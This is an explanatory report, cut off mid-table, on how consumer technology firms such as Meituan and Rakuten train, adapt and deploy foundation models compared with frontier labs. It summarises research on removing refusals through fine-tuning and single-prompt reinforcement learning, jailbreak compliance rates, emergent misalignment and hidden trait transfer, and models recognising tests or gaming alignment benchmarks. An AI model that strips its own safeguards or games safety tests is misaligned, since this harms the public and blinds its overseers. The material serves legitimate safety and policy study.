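# How consumer technology firms outside the frontier labs build, test and deploy their own foundation models

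## Which firms build these models, and what they are compared with

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or describing a photograph. The best known come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies are frontier labs, meaning that building models is their main work and their models are among the most capable in the world at release. Some companies whose main business is shopping, delivery, games or social media now train foundation models too. These are consumer platform firms. Meituan, a Chinese meal delivery company, announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on June 30, 2026, and put it online for anyone to download. Roblox, a gaming platform, has built one that makes three-dimensional objects.

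Frontier labs publish long safety documents about their models and let some outsiders test them. Comparing consumer platform firms with these labs is hard because some companies belong to both groups and the labs' own reporting and testing have serious gaps.

### How a foundation model is made

Every foundation model is a neural network, made up of many simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights to improve the network's output. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, so "1.6 trillion parameters" describes a model's size.

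The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of data. In pretraining, they train the network on this data. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal, but it only continues text, whether or not the result is useful.

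Post-training shapes a model's behavior. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward some outputs and penalize others. The rewards can be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Safety training, which happens at this stage, teaches the model which requests to answer, which to answer only in part and which to refuse.

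Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A firm that does not want to spend that much can start from an existing model, called a base model, and carry out only the later stages of development. It can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

A model is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One common component is a runtime filter, a separate program that checks prompts or outputs while the model is in use. The assistant in a delivery app is also a system, so its safety depends on the model, the filter and the design of the app.

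A developer can keep a model's parameters, called weights, on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them as open weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing gives up some control, because the company cannot enforce its filter on other people's computers or recall copies they have downloaded.

Meituan released its June model, *LongCat-2.0*, openly, with a model card, a short document describing the model's use, test results and limits. In the card, Meituan reports 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which about 48 billion, or 3%, are active for any one token. This is because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. It therefore needs far less computation than its total size suggests, though whoever runs it still needs enough memory for the whole model. Pretraining used more than 35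 trillion tokens.

### The firms and their models

Meituan formed its LongCat team in 2023 and launched its first model only in 2025, Reuters reported when LongCat-2.0 appeared. It launched LongCat-2.5 on November 2, 2026, according to TechNode's *Meituan launches LongCat-2.5 multimodal AI model for extended coding tasks* (2026). The new model is the same total size as LongCat-2.0 but is better at visual understanding and coding. In Meituan's own tests, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, two Anthropic models that the business outlet Caixin (财新网) dates to May and July 2026 in *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026). If those scores hold up outside the company, a food-delivery firm was roughly four to six months behind Anthropic's released models.

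Other retailers have built smaller or narrower models. JD.com, an online retailer that delivers from its own warehouses, announced ChatRhino, a language model for retail, logistics and other industries, in July 2023. Rakuten, the Japanese shopping company, released RakutenAI-7B in 2024 to improve performance in Japanese. The clearest case in Latin America is iFood, the Brazilian delivery app. Its owner, Prosus, has developed what it calls a Large Commerce Model, which learns from customers' behavior to predict what they will want next.

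The gaming company Roblox has a model called Cube 3D, which turns a typed request such as "orange safety cone" into a three-dimensional object that a game can use. Roblox describes the method as an extension of how language models work. Its engineers found a way to break shapes into tokens, and Cube 3D predicts the next shape token until the object is complete. Roblox released a version for anyone to download and planned to extend the model to whole scenes. Tencent, which publishes games and runs the messaging app WeChat, has a much broader program called Hunyuan. Bengio and colleagues list one of its models, Hunyuan-Large, as an example of a general-purpose language system, alongside GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

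The social media firms differ just as much from one another. Kuaishou, a short-video app, launched the video generator Kling in June 2024 and offers it to people who make films and advertisements. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing photographs and recommendations, released a general language model, dots.llm1, with open weights in June 2025. In 2024, Pinterest's engineers described Pinterest Canvas, an image generator that can place a product photograph against a new background. Naver, the Korean search and shopping company, can be loosely grouped with these firms. In its 2024 technical report, it describes its HyperCLOVA X models as tailored to Korean language and culture.

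Several of these model families have changed since those dates. The term "foundation model" covers systems with very different safety risks. Cube 3D, which generates objects such as furniture and traffic cones, can produce offensive or infringing objects but will not plan a cyberattack. LongCat-2.5, a coding agent with 1.6 trillion parameters, might help with one. A test that is essential for LongCat-2.5 could therefore be pointless for Cube 3D.

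### Reasons for building in-house

Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, said on an earnings call on August 28, 2026 that the company would not become a "token factory", meaning a business that sells model output by volume, according to a Beijing News report (秦, 2026, *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破*). He said that its models would support the main business by improving things for users and merchants and making the company more efficient. In a Meituan demonstration described in the same report, LongCat-2.5 analyzed a brand's sales channels, found that payments had grown 23.2% while the channel's profit had fallen 1.7%, and suggested how to move resources between channels. Meituan had already put earlier LongCat versions into assistants that recommend restaurants, order food and book hotel rooms, according to Reuters.

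This fits LongCat-2.0 only loosely. In the model card, Meituan stresses coding, autonomous agents and compatibility with developer tools such as Claude Code. Reuters noted that the launch announcement featured a gaming website and a novel, and suggested that Meituan, facing thin margins, might be looking for new revenue. That was outside speculation, and Wang's statement two months later suggests a different motive. In either case, the result is a general-purpose agent that people with no connection to food delivery can download and use.

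Dependence on other firms is a strong concern for a Chinese company. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and summarizes a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts this among the costly choices the company has made for safety. The obvious domestic suppliers are Alibaba and ByteDance, but Alibaba competes directly with Meituan in shopping through AI agents. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese-made processors, but it does not name the maker, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim. In The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*, the journalist connects this to the computing power Meituan needs every day to route couriers, forecast demand and answer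 customers, which a domestic chip supply would protect from the next round of controls.

Owning the weights can also lower running costs. For LongCat-2.5, Meituan's engineers stored the intermediate values and the weights of the model's expert parts in 4 bits each, instead of the 8 used in their earlier setup, and adapted the calculations to their chips. By the company's measurements, the model then handled about 40% more text in the same time, and users waited about 16% less for the first word of an answer. A customer who rents a closed model through an API cannot make such changes. These measurements do not show whether the savings cover the cost of training.

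Roblox's main asset is data. The company explains that most systems for generating 3D objects reconstruct shapes from flat images because there are too few real 3D models to learn from. It compares the results to a racetrack on a film set, which looks convincing until someone walks behind it. Roblox has real 3D models because users build objects on its platform. JD.com made a related argument for ChatRhino, which combined general training data with data from the company's own supply chain. Naver and Rakuten give language as their reason: models from American labs learn mostly from English, and a search or shopping company in Seoul or Tokyo loses customers if its assistant writes awkward Korean or Japanese.

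### What counts as non-frontier

People often call these firms "non-frontier" developers, a term with no agreed definition. People use three tests, at least implicitly: whether the firm's models are among the most capable available when they come out, what the firm's main business is, and whether it has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require.

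*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with published frontier AI safety policies. They include Amazon, Meta, xAI and Naver, but not Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent or Meituan. The list covers only documents published up to December 2025, so a company missing from it may have an internal policy or may have published one since.

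| Firm | Capability in late 2026 | Main business | In METR's December 2025 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Some months behind the leaders | Shopping, cloud computing | No |
| ByteDance | Some months behind the leaders | Short video | No |
| Tencent | Behind the leaders | Games, messaging | No |
| Amazon | Behind the leaders | Shopping, cloud computing | Yes |
| Meta | Behind the leaders, though METR groups it with them | Social media | Yes |
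| xAI | Behind the leaders, level with them at times | Building models | Yes |

The tests give conflicting results for almost every firm. Meta is a social media company by revenue, but it has a framework, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of risks inside "frontier AI developers", included it with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Amazon passes the framework test but fails on capability and business. Unlike a consumer platform firm, xAI began as a model developer; it bought the social network X in 2025 and now belongs to SpaceX. Naver may be the oddest result, because it has a published framework even though few people would name it among the makers of the world's strongest models. Alibaba does not appear in METR's list, although developers all over the world use its open-weight Qwen models.

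Most people judge whether a firm is a frontier lab by the capability of its models, but this is the least stable test. xAI's Grok 4 led a widely used independent index in July 2025 and lost the lead within weeks. If only the very best public models count, the frontier labs at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of the six firms in the table qualifies. If models up to six months behind also count, several of the six qualify, and so does Meituan by its own scores. Several laws use compute thresholds, which give a different set of firms.

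The frameworks also differ in content. METR checked the twelve policies for nine elements, including capability thresholds, protection of the weights against theft, and conditions for stopping deployment or development. Meta's policy contains all nine. Amazon's has eight and lacks conditions for halting development. xAI's has six. Naver's has five, and METR did not find capability thresholds or measures to secure the weights in it, both of which help make such a policy effective. The policies also cover different threats. Amazon's covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, while Meta's, according to METR's summary, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

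Classifying firms by their main business is the most workable approach, because that does not change with each model release. On that basis, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Amazon and Meta are consumer platform firms, although cloud computing is a large part of Alibaba's and Amazon's business, and xAI is not. "Non-frontier" then means only that a firm's main business is not developing models, and does not imply that its models are weak. Amazon and Meta both run consumer businesses and have published frameworks, so it is hard to argue that a consumer firm cannot write one.

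### The frontier-lab baseline in late 2026

Frontier labs now publish several kinds of safety document. One is the system card, which accompanies a major model and is longer than a model card. It describes the lab's safety tests and safeguards. Much of it covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it could act beyond human control. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

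The framework is supposed to settle in advance what happens after a bad result. It names a level of capability and the protections required before a model at that level goes into use. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and companies rewrite them. METR's comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. According to criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, version 3 dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

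Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models together. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, runs to roughly 60 pages and is organized around eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its monitoring would probably limit the harm if one of these judgments were wrong. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of the models. A typical model card has nothing similar. Meituan's card for LongCat-2.0 consists of a technical description, benchmark scores, instructions for running the model, the license and a short request that developers assess accuracy, safety and fairness before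 any sensitive use.

The rest of the baseline is testing by outsiders, which varies widely in depth. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably, based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. Outside review can also change what a lab publishes. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report and later updated its review. In the update, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text accordingly.

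None of this proves safety, and the best evidence on that point concerns Anthropic, one of the labs that discloses most. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

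Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A consumer platform firm that copied Anthropic's practice in every detail would have done far more than most, but by the review's verdict it would still lack good grounds for ruling out misalignment. Comparing a firm with the leading labs therefore doesn't show whether its practice is sufficient. The safety argument METR found most persuasive was that the models could not yet do much harm, and that argument gets weaker with each more capable release from any developer.

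Later work with deeper access confirmed how fast that margin can shrink. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers move faster.

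Better access would not entirely remove the difficulty. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra also argues that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game the test.

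## Where the models and their training data come from

A consumer platform firm can train a foundation model from scratch, continue training a model whose weights another developer has published, or distill a stronger model. Projects often combine these methods. The choice matters for safety because it determines how much the firm can find out about what its model learned and how much others have already shaped the model's behavior.

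### Training from scratch

Meituan's fullest account of its method is the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), which describes an earlier model. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters, about a third as many as LongCat-2.0, and uses an average of 27 billion of them per token.

To save compute, the engineers first searched for good training settings on a network an eighth as wide as the planned one. They then gave a 14-layer network random weights, trained it on tens of billions of tokens, and stacked two copies to make the 28-layer starting point for the full model. In trials on a smaller model, the stacked network's errors rose at first, then fell quickly and ended below those of a network started at random. No other company's weights went into the model, because the original 14 layers started from random numbers.

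Meituan's main training run used about 20 trillion tokens and took less than 30 days. The team extracted text from web pages, used a classifier to remove poor documents, screened the rest for fluency and completeness, and removed near-duplicates. They reduced the share of advertising, sports and job listings and raised the share of science. In the later phase, code and scientific and technical material made up 70% of the mixture. The model then trained on more reasoning and coding material, some of it synthetic, and on long books, novels and whole code repositories. To keep test questions out of the training data, the team dropped any web or code document that shared a 13-token sequence with a known test set.

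A firm that does all this can decide what to leave out of its training data, such as home addresses or laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. In its account of pretraining, Meituan describes filters for quality, duplicates and leaked test questions, but none for dangerous or personal information. It publishes no list of websites or datasets, and it does not say whether the data included customers' orders or restaurant reviews. Meituan discloses even less about LongCat-2.0, whose model card gives the number of training tokens but not where they came from. The company's actual filtering may be better or worse than these documents suggest.

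Companies that train a model from scratch may still borrow from other developers. Meituan adapted LongCat-Flash's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, from DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for its open-weight models. It also took part of its method for splitting text into tokens from GPT-4. Unlike these designs, answers generated by another model can bring that model's learned behavior into the training data. For mathematics, the LongCat team had "several different LLMs" solve each problem and kept the most consistent solution. The team does not name those models, which could be Meituan's own, open ones or a rival's. Xiaohongshu was stricter about pretraining. Its engineers wrote in their 2025 technical report on dots.llm1 that they had used no synthetic data at that stage.

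### Building on another firm's weights

Starting from someone else's model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. *中国模型，全球底座* (苗正, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the cost of training a large model from scratch at tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, and their license allows commercial use and modification. A firm can then continue training the model on its own text, or fine-tune it on examples of the answers the firm wants. Free software packages have reduced much of that work to a single command.

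Rakuten is the best-documented case among consumer platform firms. Rakuten (2025) unveiled Rakuten AI 3.0 on December 18, 2025, calling it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. GENIAC, a government program that subsidizes computing for Japanese AI developers, supported the project. Rakuten published the weights on March 17, 2026. In the announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" and its own bilingual data, engineering and research, but did not name any model it had started from.

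苗正 reports that within hours, developers opened the configuration file, which tells software how to load the model, and found the model type listed as DeepSeek-V3. The model's size also matches, since Rakuten's model card gives 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, the same figures that Meituan's engineers list for DeepSeek-V3.1.

This evidence shows only that the models share a design, because anyone could train DeepSeek's architecture from random weights and get the same parameter counts. Rakuten's handling of the license is more telling. Kocpc, a technology blog and a weaker source than the others here, reports that Rakuten released the model without DeepSeek's license file and added a notice later. DeepSeek publishes its weights under the MIT license, which requires anyone who redistributes them to keep the copyright notice. A company that had used only the published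 design would have had little reason to add one. Together with Rakuten's own reference to the open-source community, this makes it very likely that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. As of July 2026, however, the model card did not name DeepSeek.

Rakuten had been more open about an earlier model, RakutenAI-7B. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, says it is based on Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French developer Mistral, and that Rakuten enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to handle Japanese more efficiently. A Japanese AI researcher quoted by Kocpc asked why the company had been honest about Mistral but not about DeepSeek.

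Rakuten has been open about its general approach. Two months after the release, its chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, argued in an opinion submitted to a government council on digital policy, 三木谷 (2026), *AI の導入・活用の徹底的な強化に向けた意見*, that Japan would fall behind if it insisted on making everything at home. He said the state should keep funding domestic AI built on global open models, as long as these raised no security problems. This argument is reasonable, but it is also a reason to name the base model, because officials cannot check a model for security problems if they do not know where it came from.

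The same thing happens outside consumer platforms. HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, introduced its M3 model in September 2026 as "100% Saudi". 苗正 writes that readers noticed the model had the same total and active parameter counts as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and that the person who had announced it then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on MiniMax's work. In both cases outsiders found the origin through technical details that the company had left visible. It would be harder to detect the origin if a firm changed the architecture slightly and renamed the files.

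A firm in Rakuten's position controls the Japanese text and examples of good answers it adds, and the decision to release the model. Everything else comes from the base model, including its knowledge, its refusal behavior, and any mistakes or weaknesses the firm doesn't find and repair. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a relative of V3, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Rakuten AI 3.0 may behave differently, but Rakuten's engineers can test it for the same weakness.

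The firm can know only what the first developer has disclosed about the earlier training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens from "diverse sources". The assessors gave DeepSeek no credit for disclosing the name of its web crawler, which website owners need to block it. They note that someone had asked for the name on the company's public code page and received no response.

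Building on another company's model limits what a firm can promise about training data. In October 2025 two Rakuten managers described the company's safeguards to a Japanese ministry panel on AI security (Saito and Hirate 2025, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*). They said Rakuten strictly controls its training data to keep sensitive information out. They also saw no great risk of poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that teach a model to answer improper questions, because Rakuten's development process did not expose it to such attacks. That may be true of the data Rakuten handles, but the company can't say the same of the trillions of tokens that DeepSeek gathered.

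The supply of base models is also becoming less certain. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has published a risk-management framework under which it may restrict the release of those weights. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an order to exclude DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, found it unclear whether the order covers models that others have fine-tuned from DeepSeek's or trained on its outputs. If it does, a government supplier will need to know whether a model was built with DeepSeek's models or outputs, even when its maker credits only "the community".

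### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

A base model released for chat usually comes with safety training, but firms often lose its effects when they fine-tune the model. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, and fine-tuning adjusts the same weights. If the new examples include no harmful requests, nothing in the procedure rewards the model for refusing them, so it can gradually stop refusing while keeping the underlying knowledge.

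*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the fragility of safety training to the opening words of an answer. Safety training mainly makes the model more likely to begin with a phrase like "I cannot". A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to change that opening, and the rest of the answer then tends to continue much as it would have without safety training.

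*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how fine-tuning changes the share of harmful answers models give to 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as the judge. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50%.

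Those ten examples were meant to undermine the models' safeguards. The same paper's result for harmless data is more relevant to a shopping company. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. A firm can therefore weaken its base model's refusals even if it fine-tunes the model only on customer service data.

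The problem has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published *GRP-Obliteration*, a method that weakens a model's refusals using a single prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. The model under attack writes several answers, a second model scores them by how fully they comply, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The team tested the method on 15 open models. For one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the share of adversarial prompts that drew out harmful behavior rose from 13% to 93% on a benchmark with 44 categories of harm. Most of those categories are unrelated to fake news, so the training had weakened refusal in general.

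Fine-tuning can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data explained that the insecure code was for a security class. The damage therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a filter for forbidden topics alone would have missed.

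A careful firm can repair much of this. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that adding a few hundred safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning data, about 3% of the total, made models considerably safer. The obvious check is to run the same harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. In its model card for Rakuten AI 3.0, Rakuten warns that the model may produce unsafe outputs and asks users to add safeguards. The card gives no before-and-after figures, though Rakuten may have them internally.

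None of these repairs protects an open-weight model from someone who wants to undo them. Only a firm that does its own pretraining can leave dangerous knowledge out from the start, an option Rakuten lacked. Knowledge that a model never acquired is much harder to bring back than a refusal is to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, with no visible loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

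### Distillation and the September 2026 dispute

In distillation, a firm sends many prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, and discards the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the remaining ones. The student learns more from each example if the firm can also get the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. The firm controls the prompts, the filtering and the student's weights, but it usually knows only what is public about the teacher's training data.

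The student's skills and habits depend on what the firm asks the teacher. A firm that requests only solutions to programming problems gets programming skill and few examples of refusal, so it has to supply the safety training itself. The student can also pick up less visible traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), a teacher model that had been made to prefer owls wrote only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference transferred when teacher and student had the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. This is therefore mostly a concern for firms that distill one version of a model family into another, and less so for firms that train on a foreign competitor's answers.

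In a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 to train their own models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is a legitimate technique. They object to the scale, and to the use of proxy services to get around regional blocks and the American companies' terms of use. They also alleged that developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them, and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked.

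Alibaba is the only consumer platform firm among the six the advisory names; the other five are mainly AI developers. The agencies allege that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its own models' software engineering, customer service dialogue, and image and character creation. Better customer service dialogue would be useful to Alibaba's shopping business. Meituan, Tencent and ByteDance are not among the six, but that is not evidence of whether they distilled other companies' models.

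Beijing responded the next day. The foreign ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In July the commerce ministry had claimed that many American AI companies had trained on the outputs of Chinese models.

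Chen and Li also object that the agencies supplied no evidence. The advisory describes methods and models in detail, but it doesn't show how the agencies know this. NSA, CISA and FBI write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of models to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3. The Chinese ministries defended distillation in general, which the agencies had already accepted, but in these reports they do not address the specific charge that Alibaba and the others used proxies to break terms of use.

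The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the stolen answers less useful. A firm that distills without permission now has to consider that some of its training data may be deliberately wrong. According to the advisory, Chinese developers already check for such countermeasures. Anyone who later builds on the resulting open weights also inherits any errors those checks missed.

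### Training on what users post, buy and build

Consumer platform firms have data from their own users that a frontier lab cannot easily match, including posts, reviews, chats with assistants, sale listings, purchase records and objects built for games. Prosus trains its commerce model on customers' behavior. Meituan used internal reports of business risks as one source of prompts for LongCat-Flash's safety training, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report*.

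European data protection law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. A company can ask for consent and train only on data from users who agree. Or it can rely on legitimate interests, if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and shows that users' rights do not outweigh that aim. It can then train on data from everyone who does not object. Most large platforms that train on user content use an opt-out arrangement like this, both inside and outside Europe. They revise their terms often, and the ones described here date from 2024 and 2025.

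Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on European adults' public posts and comments and on their conversations with Meta AI. It excluded private messages between friends and family, and the accounts of people under 18. Users who objected had to fill in a form. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, extended its training to the data of members in the European Union, Canada and Hong Kong in November 2025. The setting is on by default, and switching it off stops future use but does not undo past training. Pinterest's terms of April 2025 allow it to train its image generator, Pinterest Canvas, on users' content no matter when they posted it, unless they opt out.

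Reddit, a network of discussion forums, mostly sells its data to others. It told investors in February 2024 that its licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total. It offered users no setting to keep a public post out of those deals, so their only practical option was to delete the post. Reddit's public content policy requires licensees to respect such deletions, which works for a database but is much less effective for a model already trained on the post.

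User-made game assets raise a question of ownership as well as privacy. Roblox's terms leave the rights to an object with its creator and give the company a broad license to use it. Many of the platform's users are children, so some of the objects in the training data could be their work. Excluding minors, as Meta does, would be harder for Roblox because it would remove much of what makes the platform's data unusual.

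On May 23, 2025, four days before Meta was due to start the training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a request from the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW for an injunction to block it. In one of the most detailed rulings on this subject, the court held on a provisional review that training an AI model was a legitimate aim and that Meta had no milder but equally effective way to pursue it, because the necessary quantity of data could not be reliably anonymized.

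Balancing the interests was the difficult part. The judges accepted that the data would include sensitive information and details about third parties and children, since an adult's public post may well show somebody else's child. They counted in Meta's favor that the posts were already public and open to search engines, that Meta had announced its plans in 2024 and notified users, and that people could object or make their posts private. Meta had also committed to leaving out direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The organization also argued that Meta was unlawfully combining data from Facebook and Instagram, which the EU's Digital Markets Act restricts. The court disagreed because Meta was not linking one person's data across the two services.

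The judgment came from interim proceedings and does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe. It also depends heavily on the posts being public. Purchase histories, delivery addresses and chats with a shopping assistant are not public, so the judgment offers little support to a firm that wants to train a general model on them.

Brazil's data protection authority was harsher at first. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilian users' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. It lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out the data of people under 18 until the authority had ruled on its use. Training then resumed on an opt-out basis, so the two decisions ended up fairly similar.

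### Why data is hard to remove after training

Opting out after a model has been trained achieves little because the model does not store posts as separate records. Each training example shifts a very large number of weights by tiny amounts, and later examples shift the same weights again. No index connects a person to a set of parameters. However, models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, so they do retain some of the information.

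The only sure way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data. No company will do this for each request when a training run takes a month and thousands of chips. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion means retraining only one. This takes less computation, but the combined models tend to be less accurate, and the method is poorly suited to a single network with a trillion parameters.

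Other researchers adjust the finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material, but the change can be superficial. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested several such methods and found that the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the models were compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits, a routine step to make them cheaper to run. The adjustments had been so small that rounding erased them. Meituan now stores the expert parts of LongCat-2.5 in 4 bits, so a firm like it would have to repeat any deletion test on the compressed version that customers use.

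Regulators can take the blunter step of making a company delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, which had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had built with them. That was feasible for a small firm with the only copy. If a company has published its weights, the same order would cover the copy on its own servers but not the copies other people have downloaded.

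## How safety rules are turned into training

A written safety rule, such as one against helping customers get prescription drugs without a prescription, has no effect on a shopping assistant's model until someone turns it into training material. Meituan has described how it does this in one dense paragraph, and JD.com in a full paper.

### Meituan's policy and its training examples

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* of September 2025 describes a content safety policy with more than 40 categories of query and five types of response: comply, comply with guideline, soft refuse, soft refuse with guideline, and hard refuse. The policy is an internal document, and the report does not define the five types. "With guideline" probably means that the model adds advice or a warning to its answer. The invented queries below show how a delivery app might apply the types on that reading.

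| Response type | Invented query | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Which herbal teas do people drink before bed? | Suggests several |
| Comply with guideline | Can I get an over-the-counter sleep aid tonight? | Lists options and warns against driving afterwards |
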